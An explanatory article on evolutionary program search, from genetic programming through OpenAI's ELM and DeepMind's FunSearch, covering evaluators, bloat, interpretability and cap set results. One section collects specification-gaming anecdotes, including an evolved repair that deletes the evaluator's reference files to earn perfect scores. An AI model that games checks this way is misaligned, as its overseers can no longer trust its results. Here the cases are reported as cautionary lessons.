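# LLM-guided evolutionary program search: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and their successors

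## Evolving programs before language models

LLM-guided evolutionary program search is an automated method for writing programs through repeated trial. A large language model (LLM) rewrites existing programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best-scoring versions become the material for the next round. The best-known systems are FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind. Users have applied them to open problems in mathematics, job scheduling in data centres and low-level code for computer chips. From the 1980s on, researchers ran the same loop with random edits instead of a language model, and they called it genetic programming.

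The method suits problems that are hard to solve but easy to score. Drawing up a good timetable for a large school is hard, but a computer can count the clashes in a finished one almost instantly. It can therefore produce many timetables, keep those with the fewest clashes, vary them a little and repeat, and nobody has to know in advance how to build a good one. The scores must come in degrees, so that a timetable with ten clashes ranks above one with twelve. Otherwise the search is just guessing, as it would be for finding the factors of a number, because multiplying two candidates shows whether they are correct but not how close they are to the right pair.

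### How genetic programming works

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the standard version of genetic programming, in which each program is a tree. The expression max(x + x, x + 3·y) has max at its root, the two additions below it, and the variables and the number 3 at the leaves. The user chooses which functions can appear at the inner nodes (perhaps only the four operations of arithmetic) and which variables and constants can appear at the leaves. This vocabulary is usually much smaller than that of an ordinary programming language because the search cuts branches off one tree and grafts them onto another at random, so every function has to accept whatever any other function returns. Division gets a protected form, written %, which returns 1 when the divisor is zero, so that a random graft doesn't crash the program.

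A run then goes like this:

1. The computer builds a population of random trees, normally at least 500 of them.
2. It runs every program on a set of test inputs and computes its fitness, a number for how close the program's behaviour comes to what the user asked for.
3. It selects parents. In the common tournament method it draws a few programs at random and takes the fittest of them, so good programs breed more often and mediocre ones keep some chance.
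4. It makes children. Crossover replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another; mutation replaces a random branch with a freshly generated one. (This is the step that language models later took over.)
5. The children form the next generation, and the computer returns to step 2 until a program is good enough or the generations run out, typically after ten to fifty.

Traditionally, crossover produces about 90% of the children and mutation only about 1%, with unaltered copies making up most of the rest. Some runs also split the population into separately evolving subpopulations, called islands, so that the descendants of one early success do not crowd out everything else.

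Poli and colleagues work through a toy run with only four programs. The target is the function x² + x + 1, and the score is the total error at 21 points between −1 and 1:

E(f) = Σ |f(x) − (x² + x + 1)|, for x = −1.0, −0.9, …, 0.9, 1.0

Zero is perfect. The four random starting programs do badly, though not equally badly.

| Program | Simplifies to | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | 7.7 |
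| 1 + x·x | x² + 1 | 11.0 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 17.98 |
| x·(−1 − (−2)) | x | 28.7 |

To mutate the program 2 + 0, the computer picks the leaf 2, deletes it and grows a random branch in its place. In this example the branch is x % x, so the new program is (x % x) + 0. A number divided by itself is 1, and protected division also returns 1 at x = 0, so the program now computes the constant 1. At x = 1, where the target is 3, the error rises from 1 to 2, but at x = −0.5, where the target is 0.75, it falls from 1.25 to 0.25. The total error over all 21 points falls from 17.98 to 11.0, so the child is better than its parent.

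Crossover then replaces the first x of the product in 1 + x·x with the branch x + 1 from another parent. The result is 1 + (x + 1)·x, which expands to exactly the target. Poli and colleagues acknowledge that they contrived this outcome and that a real run is not guaranteed to find an exact solution.

The score doesn't measure how a program looks, so (x % x) + 0 ranks equal to 1, even though nobody would write the number that way.

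### What a score can miss

The fitness measure is often the only part of the search that reflects what the user wants. An *evaluator* is the program that runs a candidate and returns its score, or rejects the candidate as invalid. Some evaluators are *exact checkers*, which prove that an output has the required property. For example, a program that multiplied out 1 + (x + 1)·x and compared the coefficients with those of x² + x + 1 would be an exact checker. The 21-point error is a *proxy score*, a number from a simulator, a benchmark or a numerical approximation that stands in for what the user wants. The user wants the two curves to coincide everywhere, but the evaluator compares them at only 21 points.

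Several kinds of mistake are possible even in the toy problem. A *false acceptance* happens when the evaluator gives a good score to an invalid output. For example, if the evaluator skipped every input on which a program crashed, a program that crashed on all 21 inputs would have a total error of zero.

A *narrow test* is a different fault, in which the output does well on the scored cases but worse on others that matter. If the vocabulary also includes the sine function and the constant π, x² + x + 1 + sin(10πx) gets a perfect score of zero, because the sine term is zero at every multiple of 0.1. Halfway between those points, the program is off by 1.

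An *unscored property* is something users care about that the score leaves out, such as stability, simplicity, novelty or the tidiness of an expression like (x % x) + 0. An exact checker protects against false acceptance if its own code is right, but it can't catch failures in unscored properties because it checks only the property it was written to check.

### Whether people could understand the results

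People who call an evolved program understandable may mean different things. A program is *readable* if a programmer can follow what each line does. It is *explained* if someone can say why it scores well and predict where it will fail. It is *instructive* if reading it gave people an idea that led to a further result. A program can have one of these properties without the next. For example, a programmer can easily read the line "multiply the remaining space by 0.37" without knowing why the number is not 0.5.

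Genetic programming often produced programs that were hard to read, usually because of *bloat*, the growth of evolved programs without a matching gain in score. Bloat is common enough that practitioners routinely cap the size or depth of the program trees. *GP & Bloat* (2010), a set of university lecture slides, lists two biases that cause it, both of which can operate even when longer programs are no better at the task.

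Removal bias comes from dead code. Many evolved trees contain branches that cannot affect the output, like the x + 3 in 0·(x + 3), where the product is always zero. If crossover replaces code inside such a branch, the child keeps its parent's score. Dead branches tend to be small, so these replacements remove little code, but the replacement subtree can be any size. The surviving children are therefore larger, on average, than their parents.

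Poli and colleagues think crossover bias, the oversampling of short programs, is an important cause of bloat. Swapping branches between trees doesn't change the average program size, since one tree gains what the other loses, but it produces many very small trees. Most of these are too simple to score well, so selection removes them and the average size of the remaining programs rises. Poli and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Dignum and Poli in which populations that started with the mix of sizes favoured by crossover bloated more.

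The standard remedy is *parsimony pressure*, a charge for length. In its simplest form the user adds a fixed cost c per node to the error:

F = E + c × (number of nodes)

With c = 0.1, the five-node program (x % x) + 0 scores 11.5 and the single leaf 1 scores 11.1, so the shorter program wins. But c is hard to choose. With c = 2, the leaf 1 scores 13 and beats the perfect seven-node solution 1 + (x + 1)·x, which scores 14. Many researchers therefore keep length and error as separate objectives and retain every program that no rival beats on both. The user then chooses from programs that range from short and rough to long and accurate.

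#### The circuit and the antenna

Bloated programs are tedious to read, but a patient reader can at least simplify them. Evolved hardware can be harder to understand. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) used a genetic algorithm, a relative of genetic programming that evolves strings of bits rather than program trees. The bits configured a 10 × 10 corner of a real reconfigurable chip, and the task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone with no clock and no components outside the chip.

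Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits. A desktop computer loaded it onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored it by the difference between the average output voltages for the two frequencies. Earlier experiments had failed when they recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1. Measuring the voltages allowed the search to reward partial improvements, which it needed to make progress. By about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations of 50 candidates each and took two to three weeks.

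Thompson then tested which parts of the circuit mattered by clamping cells to a constant value and checking whether its behaviour changed. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet clamping one of them, whose own output was unused, badly degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells but did not settle which. Later probing narrowed down the explanation without settling it. The circuit is inactive during each input pulse, yet it reaches the right answer within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. Neither a software simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behaviour. Engineers could read the wiring diagram cell by cell, but it omitted part of what made the circuit work.

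The score also covered only a narrow range of conditions. The circuit behaved correctly across the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but its output began to flicker when the chip was warmer or cooler. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another region of the same chip, it lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored full performance. He proposed scoring future candidates on about ten chips at once, held at different temperatures. Thompson had deliberately removed the usual rules of digital design to see what the search would do without them, so his circuit is good evidence about unconstrained search on physical hardware but weaker evidence about what evolved formulas generally look like.

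The method used to evolve an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites is closer to genetic programming. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe an encoding in which each node of a tree is a construction step. A "forward" step adds a piece of wire of a given length, and "rotate" steps change the direction of the next piece. An evolved program that builds the wanted object directly, as this one does, is a *constructor program*. One that searches for the object within a time limit is a *search program*. In both cases the result is the object, not the program. The engineers fixed the rest of the antenna program by hand, including the first stub of wire and, in the early design, a rule that copied one evolved arm into four. The fixed, human-written part around the part that evolves is called a *skeleton*.

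A simulator scored each design by multiplying three penalties, so lower scores were better. The penalties were for power reflected back at the feed, error in the gain (the strength of the signal in each direction), and directions in which the gain fell below the required minimum. While the first design was in flight testing, a change in the mission's orbit changed the requirements. Within a month the team had rewritten the score and evolved a second antenna. NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* gives the launch date as 22 March 2006. Each satellite carries two antennas. In tests on a mock-up, two of the contractor's conventional antennas reached 38% efficiency, one of each type reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%.

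Advocates of genetic programming liked to judge it by such results. John Koza of Stanford, whose 1992 book gave the method its usual form, promoted the standard of "human-competitive" results, meaning evolved designs that match human work on outside measures such as patents and publication. Poli and colleagues credit the field with a number of these, including patentable inventions. In 2004, Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered the first antenna for an award based on this standard. They claimed to meet three of its eight criteria, arguing that they had published the work and that their antenna met the mission's requirements while the contractor's did not. In the entry's abstract, they claimed only that the two antennas were comparable in performance.

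All of these grounds concern the output, so a design can be human-competitive even if nobody has explained why it works. The antenna's program is a readable list of wires and turns, but reading it does not show why those turns give an even signal. The engineers' confidence came from the simulator and from measurements in a test chamber. The score also did not measure how easily an antenna could be built to the required precision. Branching antennas did well in simulation but were hard to build that precisely, so the team ruled out branches for the second design.

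#### Formulas people could read

Evolved programs have been more readable on problems where the user wanted a formula in the first place. *Symbolic regression*, of which the toy run above is a small example, searches for a mathematical expression that fits a set of data. If the search uses only a few familiar operations and penalizes length, the best expression can fit on one line. The same method can evolve *dispatching rules*, which compute a priority for each waiting job in a factory from quantities such as its processing time and due date. When a machine becomes free, it takes the job with the highest priority. Such a rule is a *heuristic*, meaning that it usually gives good results but doesn't guarantee them. A planner can calculate on paper which job an evolved rule will choose next, but nobody could work out the behavior of Thompson's circuit that way.

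However, short formulas can mislead. Poli and colleagues note that no combination of +, −, ×, ÷, x and the constants 0, 1 and 2 can express the exponential function exactly, so a search limited to them can only approximate it. It might return 1 + x + x²/2. At x = 1 this gives 2.5, tolerably close to the true value of about 2.72, but at x = 5 it gives 18.5 when the true value is about 148. The formula is easy to read, but a reader who took it for the law behind the data would badly misjudge where it fails.

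Researchers have also used evolved formulas to interpret other systems. Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva (2020), in *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models*, start from one decision of a complex model, generate artificial data points close to that case, and evolve a formula that imitates the model on them. The formula describes what the model does near that decision, but the method does not try to establish how far beyond it the formula holds.

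Surveys of this literature include *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) and *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024), which both draw on work that evolves interpretable features, data visualisations and stand-ins for opaque models. Some of the field's own publications suggest, however, that evolved programs are not readable by nature. *Less is More* (2022) is subtitled "A Call to Focus on Simpler Models in Genetic Programming for Interpretable Machine Learning", which implies that genetic programming does not produce simple models by default.

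Penalizing complexity also requires a way to measure it. Length is easy to count, but a short formula with nested sines can be harder to follow than a long sum. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) learns a measure of interpretability from survey responses, then rewards formulas that score well on it. This seems a sensible improvement on counting nodes, though it makes readability another proxy score, with the weaknesses that proxies have.

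In genetic programming, users mostly got readable programs by keeping the vocabulary small and penalizing length. Without such measures, the programs were often hard to read. Judging whether programs from language models are easier to understand requires evidence about those programs.

### Runs that satisfied a faulty score

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, gathered first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as "greatest hits". Readers can learn from the collection what kinds of failure occur, but not how often, because it leaves out uneventful runs.

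GenProg repairs faulty software by genetic programming and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in the right order. The evolved "repair" returned an empty list every time, and the tests falsely accepted it because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, presumably because no human programmer would have thought of leaving them out.

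Another GenProg experiment compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran. With nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave perfect scores to that candidate and the other candidates. The criterion was reasonable here, but nothing prevented candidates from accessing the evaluator's files.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to learn, within their own lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. They reshuffled the edible and poisonous objects every generation so that evolution could not build the answer into the networks. Evolution still produced high-scoring networks that had almost no internal connections and used little of their sensor input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could get everything right by doing the opposite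 of whatever had last brought a reward, without any information about the object in front of it. The test included only this order, and the researchers solved the problem by randomising it.

Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that met the formal specification and outperformed two earlier solutions by a factor of two, although another kind of optimisation had suggested that those solutions were probably the best possible. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The specification set no limit on thickness, which an optical engineer would hardly think to state. The evaluator had not malfunctioned, and more test cases would not have helped.

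Once someone noticed the problem in the output, the fix was often small, but it was not always enough. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and they used their well-tested energy model to score the candidates. The search returned an arrangement with all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid this and ran the search again, but the new low-energy arrangements violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

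## 2022–2023: language models propose the changes

Random edits usually damage ordinary code. Renaming a variable, for example, requires changing every line that uses it, and a random edit that changes only one of those lines crashes the program. A slight change to one weight in a neural network usually changes the network's behaviour only slightly, but replacing a single + with a × can make a working program useless. Genetic programming keeps programs running by restricting them to a small vocabulary, but someone has to design that vocabulary for each problem, and evolution can't produce anything outside it.

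Programmers make several connected changes at once, and public code repositories such as GitHub record millions of examples. Each change is saved as a *diff*, a list of the lines removed and added, with a *commit message*, a short note on why it was made. A language model trained on these records can propose the kinds of edits that people make.

### A model trained on edits

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), from a team at OpenAI, replaced random mutation with changes proposed by a language model. The model had 300 million parameters, which was small for the time, and was trained to predict a programmer's diff from the original file and the commit message. To mutate a program, the search gave the model the code and a commit message. In the main experiment, it chose one of three messages at random: change the main function (40% of the time), change its parameters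 (30%), or make a small change (30%).

The researchers first compared this model with genetic-programming mutation on a repair task. The program was 4-Parity, which adds four input bits and returns the remainder after division by 2. They introduced up to five bugs, first misnaming the four variables one after another and then changing the 2 to a 3. Each method had to fix all the bugs in a single mutation.

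Random mutation never repaired all five bugs in 100,000 attempts, and its success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs. If, for example, a random edit had a 1 in 20 chance of fixing any one bug, it would fix all five about once in 3.2 million attempts. The model repaired all five. Its success rate hardly changed as the number of misnamed variables grew, and dropped only with the fifth bug, which was of a different kind. Larger general-purpose models from OpenAI did better when Lehman and colleagues prompted them to make the edit.

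This is good evidence that a language model can make several connected changes in one step, but weaker evidence that it can invent, because parity is a textbook exercise and the model may have seen many correct versions in training.

### Walking robots

The main experiment used a task the model had not seen, designing robots in a two-dimensional physics simulation called Sodarace. Each robot is a set of point masses joined by springs, some of which oscillate to make it move. The search evolved Python programs that build these robots, and scored each program by how far its robot travelled over flat ground in a fixed time.

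To keep the robots varied, the researchers used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts them into a grid by height, width and mass. Each measure is divided into 12 ranges, giving 1,728 cells. Each cell keeps only its best robot, so a tall, light robot never competes with a short, heavy one. The search picks an occupied cell at random and has the model edit that robot's program. The new robot goes into the cell that matches its own height, width and mass if that cell is empty or if it outperforms the robot already there.

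The team wrote four crude starting programs by hand and did three runs from each, testing 1,024,000 edits per run. Most runs filled nearly the whole grid. Runs that started from a simple square were slower, because the heavier robots needed many squares joined together and the program first had to gain a loop or a reusable function.

Lehman and colleagues then trained the model further on the edits whose robots had been added to the grid. In new runs, the retrained model filled more cells and produced better robots, and more of its edits produced code that ran. Preliminary tests of further rounds showed diminishing returns. From nine runs with the retrained model, the team collected about 280,000 programs that reached at least half the best score for their cell. They used these programs to train models that write walkers directly, including walkers suited to a particular terrain, such as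 a tunnel.

One of the four starting programs showed a weakness in the score. It arranged the masses in a circle, and its descendants scored best on average, but they tended to move chaotically, in ways that seemed to work only on flat ground. Preliminary experiments suggested that training on them made the later models worse on other terrain, so the team left them out of the training data. The test was narrow in the sense used above, since the evaluator only ran the robots on a flat surface.

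The model also did better when the code resembled its training data. In early tests, it wrote robots as raw lists of parts. It made more useful edits once the researchers supplied an ordinary Python class with one command for adding a mass and another for adding a spring. The training data contained no Sodarace programs in either format, but it did contain ordinary Python.

### How FunSearch works

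FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", applied the idea to open research problems. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, reported larger cap sets and new bin-packing heuristics. Unlike the OpenAI team, they did not train the language model further, so all the improvement during a run comes from the growing stock of programs.

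#### The specification and the skeleton

The user gives FunSearch an evaluator and a starting program, which can be trivial. The program usually has a fixed skeleton around one function, and FunSearch rewrites only that function.

In the cap set problem, each point has n coordinates, and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. The aim is to find the largest cap set, which is a set of points with no three on a line, where lines wrap around at the edges of the grid. The skeleton calls a function, `priority`, to give every point a number. The skeleton then goes through the points from the highest number to the lowest and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The score is the size of the final set.

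The starting version of `priority` returns 0 for every point, so all points tie and the skeleton takes them in dictionary order. This produces the set of points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, which has 2ⁿ members. In two dimensions that gives 4 points, which is the maximum. In three dimensions it gives 8, but the maximum is 9, so a better function has to order the points differently.

Omar Fawzi, one of the researchers, notes in a set of slides (Fawzi (2026), in *FunSearch*) that this skeleton always produces a valid cap set, so a bad `priority` function can only make the set small. As long as the skeleton's code is correct, no invalid set can be accepted. The evaluator in the supplement's version of the code relies on this and only counts the points.

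A skeleton also restricts what the search can find. Here, for example, the priority of a point can't depend on which points are already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that skeletons improved results anyway, because the model didn't waste attempts rewriting code that people already knew how to write.

#### Choosing the parents

FunSearch splits its programs among ten islands. For each prompt, it picks an island uniformly at random and takes two programs from it.

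Within an island, it groups programs into clusters with identical scores on every test input. For cap sets, the inputs are the different values of n. Each cluster has an overall score sᵢ, such as the average over the inputs, and FunSearch picks cluster i with probability

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T), where T = T₀ · (1 − (n mod N) / N)

In this formula, n is the number of programs registered on the island so far, and the temperature T controls how strongly selection is weighted towards high scores. The supplement gives T₀ = 0.1 and N = 30,000, so T starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island gains 30,000 programs, and then jumps back to 0.1.

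If two clusters differ by 0.1 in average score, the better one is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be picked at the start of the cycle and e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely halfway through. If they differ by a whole point, the ratio is already about 22,000 at the start. When scores are whole numbers, the search therefore almost always picks the best cluster.

FunSearch then picks a program within the cluster. The paper gives this formula:

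ℓ̃ᵢ = (ℓᵢ − min ℓ) / (max ℓ + 10⁻⁶), with probability proportional to exp(ℓ̃ᵢ / T_program)

Here ℓᵢ is the negative of the program's length in characters, and T_program is 1. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that this step favours shorter programs, but the formula as printed favours longer ones. For two programs of 100 and 200 characters, ℓ is −100 and −200, so ℓ̃ is −1 for the short program and 0 for the long one, which makes the long one 2.7 times as likely to be picked. The supplement's pseudocode has the same problem. Presumably the lengths should be positive and the minus sign should go inside the exponential, in which case the short program would be picked about 62% of the time.

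With the sign corrected, this is a mild form of parsimony pressure. It favors shorter programs only among those with identical scores, so it doesn't require choosing a penalty per node.

#### The prompt, the test and the resets

The prompt shows the two chosen programs in order of score, the worse one first. FunSearch renames them `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, and a comment describes the second as an improved version of the first. The prompt ends with the header of an empty function, `priority_v2`, and a comment describing it as an improvement on `priority_v1`. The model writes the body of this function, and it does this four times for each prompt. Prompts with two earlier programs worked better than prompts with one, and adding more helped little.

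An evaluator runs each new function in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks actions such as connecting to the internet. For cap sets, the limits are 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory. FunSearch rejects results from programs that crash, exceed the limits or return an invalid output. It also rejects a function that calls one of the earlier versions. In the supplement's pseudocode, a program that fails on some inputs can still enter the database if it succeeds on at least one. FunSearch adds accepted programs to the island that supplied their parents.

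Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program and deletes all programs on the five lowest-ranked islands. It restarts each of these with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare the islands to separate small experiments. Some experiments get stuck with programs that are hard to improve, and the resets give their computing time to more promising experiments.

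### Scale and cost

FunSearch used Codey, a publicly available version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code. The researchers chose a fast model over a slower one that wrote better code because a run needs so many samples. Each published result took on the order of a million. A typical setup had 15 samplers, which query the model, and 150 evaluators on ordinary processors, all working in parallel without waiting for one another.

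In the supplement, Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a run of two million programs with StarCoder, an openly available model with 15 billion parameters, takes two days of computing, costs $800 to $1,400 and uses 250 to 500 kWh. That is less than a tenth of a cent per program. However, only 4 of 140 experiments reached the record size in the direct search for cap sets in eight dimensions.

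### Which parts matter

The researchers removed the components one at a time to find out what each contributes, and ran each version five times. Each run tried to build a particular *admissible set*, a collection of vectors that specifies how to combine small cap sets into large ones. The complete set has 3,003 vectors.

| Version | What changed | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | Nothing | 2 of 5 |
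| One parent | The prompt contains one earlier program | 1 of 5 |
| One island | All programs share a single population | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | The model always gets the original prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | The program must output the whole ordered list of vectors | 0 of 5 |

The difference between two successes and one in five runs could easily be luck. The average size of the sets is more informative, and by that measure the skeleton and the evolution of prompts mattered most. With a single island, FunSearch still found large sets but never the complete one. Even the version without a skeleton kept some human-written code, which went through the program's list and skipped any vector that broke the rules. These results come from one problem, so the ranking might differ on others.

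Romera-Paredes and colleagues also ran FunSearch with StarCoder in place of Codey. None of the five runs found the complete set, but the sets they found were still large enough to improve on the best earlier result for cap sets in high dimensions, so FunSearch didn't depend on one particular model.

The third source was random mutation, which inserted operations, deleted them and changed the inputs of existing ones, using a list that the team wrote by hand. They tuned the list so that random edits could in principle reproduce FunSearch's best programs, and they kept discovering operations they had left out. Every random run got stuck at least 240 vectors short of the complete set, even after more than 50 million programs.

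The language models clearly did better, working with about 2.5 million programs per run. But random mutation still did better than the researchers had expected, coming within about 8% of the target on the most favourable reading of its plateau. They attributed this to the skeleton and the rest of the evolutionary system. The comparison is also not quite a test against standard genetic programming, where crossover produces most of the new programs.

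### What the model contributes

Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the language model doesn't use much context about the problem. They regard it as a source of varied programs that follow the rules of the programming language and sometimes contain an interesting idea. Most of its helpful suggestions are only slightly better than earlier programs, and the evolutionary search accumulates these small gains.

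The experiments fit this account fairly well. A second model also beat earlier results, while random edits levelled off, so the quality of the suggestions matters even if no deep grasp of the problem lies behind them. However, the design of the prompt makes the claim hard to test. FunSearch removes the evaluator and the rest of the skeleton from the prompt, which leaves little more than a one-line description of the task and two earlier functions. A model can't make much use of context that it never receives. (AlphaEvolve later supplied far more.)

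Romera-Paredes and colleagues give three conditions under which FunSearch works best:

- *A fast evaluator.* At 30 seconds per program, 150 evaluators need a little over two days to test a million programs. At an hour per program they would need about nine months.
- *A graded score.* One suitable problem is MAX-SAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many of a list of logical conditions as possible and the number satisfied can serve as the score. In 2023 they considered theorem proving out of scope, since it was unclear how to score a partial proof.
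- *A part that can evolve separately.* The user has to be able to write the skeleton and leave the difficult decision to one function, as with `priority`.

These conditions determine whether the search can make progress. They don't guarantee that the score measures what the user wants, and the 21-point error in the toy example above would meet all three.

Fawzi gives a slightly different list in his 2026 slides. He keeps the fast, graded evaluation and adds that the search should be difficult and the program short. Requiring a short program limits the method to objects with some pattern. A highly regular set of 200,000 vectors may need only a few lines of code, but a set with no regularity has no description much shorter than the full list, so a search through short programs would not find it.

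## December 2023: larger cap sets

In two dimensions, the cap set problem uses a three-by-three grid of nine points, labelled 00 to 22. Three points form a line if, in each coordinate, they all agree or all differ. There are 12 lines: three rows, three columns and six diagonals, four of which wrap around the grid's edges. The points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set because no line contains three of them.

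No cap set on this grid has five points. Each row can hold at most two, so five points would have to split into two, two and one. The point alone in its row lies on three other lines, which together contain the remaining four points. Two of those four must therefore be on the same line through it, which puts three points on that line.

In four dimensions, the problem corresponds to the card game SET. Its 81 cards vary in four features with three options each, and players look for three cards that form a line. At most 20 cards can be on the table without three of them forming a line. Mathematicians study the problem partly because it is a simpler relative of the question of how many primes one can collect without three being evenly spaced. They disagree about how large cap sets can be in high dimensions.

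### From 256 points to 512

FunSearch's starting function gives every point the same score, so the skeleton goes through them in dictionary order. On the small grid it takes 00 and 01, skips 02, takes 10 and 11, and skips the last four (22, for example, is on a line with 00 and 11). The code printed in the main article breaks ties in the reverse order, so it starts from 22 and ends up with 11, 12, 21 and 22, the points without a zero. In eight dimensions, either order gives only 256 points.

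Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that the evolved functions produced cap sets that matched the best known sizes in dimensions three to seven and, in dimension eight, one larger than any previously known.

| Dimension n | Best known before | FunSearch | n-th root of FunSearch's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 2.080 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 2.115 |
| 5 | 45 | 45 | 2.141 |
| 6 | 112 | 112 | 2.196 |
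| 7 | 236 | 236 | 2.183 |
| 8 | 496 | 512 | 2.181 |

Mathematicians have proved that these sizes are the largest possible up to dimension six. The earlier 496-point set came from a complicated combination of smaller cap sets, whereas FunSearch had no instructions for combining anything. Anyone can verify the new set by checking, for each of its 130,816 pairs of points, that the third point on their line is not in the set.

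### The growth rate

Mathematicians care less about any one dimension than about how fast the maximum grows. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the *capacity* is

C = sup cₙ^(1/n)

where the supremum is taken over all n. Any single cap set gives a lower bound on C, because cap sets can be multiplied. Writing each point of one cap set in front of each point of another produces a cap set in the combined dimension. The 512 points therefore give 512² points in 16 dimensions, 512³ in 24, and so on, a growth rate of 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181.

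This is lower than the 2.196 from the 112-point set in six dimensions, and both are below the best lower bound on C at the time, 2.2180. An eight-dimensional cap set would need 586 points to match that bound. The search scored programs by the number of points in eight dimensions, and the result was a record by that measure, but it didn't improve the bound on C.

### How admissible sets give better bounds

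The better bounds come from a construction that Yves Edel published in 2004. Its usual building blocks are three cap sets in six dimensions. Block 0 has 12 points, and blocks 1 and 2 have 112 each. No line has one point in each block, or two points in block 0 and the third in block 1 or 2.

A vector of 0s, 1s and 2s then works as a recipe. The recipe (0, 2, 2) takes the first six coordinates from block 0, the next six from block 2 and the last six from block 2 again. All the points built from one recipe form a cap set. To combine several recipes safely, mathematicians use an admissible set, which satisfies two conditions:

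- Every vector has the same number w of non-zero entries, and no two vectors have them in the same places.
- For any three vectors, there is a place where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order.

For example, the vectors (0, 2, 2), (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0) have middle entries 2, 0 and 1. Three points, one built from each of these recipes, can't form a line because their middle blocks can't. The first condition deals with lines that have two points from the same recipe.

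More recipes mean more points, but every 0 in a recipe brings in the small block, so that recipe contributes fewer points. Applying the construction twice makes this loss smaller. The first application uses six recipes, each with a single 0, to combine the original blocks into larger ones in 36 dimensions. The new block 0 has 72 × 112⁵ points and the other two have 112⁶, so a 0 now reduces a recipe's contribution by a factor of only 112/72, or about 1.6, instead of 9.3.

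The second round can use I(11, 7), a complete admissible set of vectors with 11 entries, 7 of them non-zero. It has 330 vectors, one for each choice of the 7 non-zero places. In 396 dimensions this gives 330 × (72/112)⁴ ≈ 56 times as many points as multiplying copies of the 112-point set. The 396th root of the total number of points is about 2.2180.

Tyrrell (2022), in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, had found I(11, 7) with a SAT solver, a general program for satisfying long lists of logical conditions. Tyrrell also calculated that even if every conceivable admissible set existed, these sets could not raise the bound above 124^(1/6) ≈ 2.233, and did not expect computer searches for more of them to increase it significantly.

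FunSearch raised the bound in several steps.

| Lower bound on C | Admissible set | Vectors | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2173 | I(10, 5) | 252 | Edel, 2004 |
| 2.2180 | I(11, 7) | 330 | Tyrrell, 2022 |
| 2.2184 | I(12, 7) | 792 | FunSearch |
| 2.2194 | I(15, 10) | 3,003 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |
| 2.2200 | A(21, 15), incomplete | 43,596 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |
| 2.2202 | A(24, 17), incomplete | 237,984 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |

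Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years. The gain of 0.0022 means about 2.7 times as many points in a thousand dimensions. It closed about 0.4% of the gap to the upper bound of 2.756, which Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017.

### The symmetry in the I(12, 7) program

More than four-fifths of the gain came after the researchers had read one of the programs. The supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues describes how this happened. The first program to produce I(12, 7) was a short loop with four conditions, and the researchers noticed some regularities in it. To see them better, they evolved the program further with a new score:

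s(A) = |A| − 10⁻⁶ × (number of vectors left out of A that have a higher priority than some vector in A)

When the second number is small, the priorities describe the set closely and the skeleton has little left to filter out. The researchers guessed that such a program would be easier to interpret. There are only 531,441 vectors with 12 entries, so the penalty is always worth less than one vector and set size still takes priority. The resulting program, printed in the main article, is longer than the original, with nine conditions instead of four, but the researchers found it more revealing. Penalizing length would therefore have pushed the search in the wrong direction here.

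The regularity shows in how the code uses positions. The loop runs through positions i = 0 to 11, but its arithmetic uses only the remainder when i is divided by 4. Its conditions compare the entry at i with those at i − 4 and i − 8. Python counts negative positions from the end, so for i = 0 these are positions 8 and 4. Each condition therefore uses entries from one of four groups: {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} or {3, 7, 11}.

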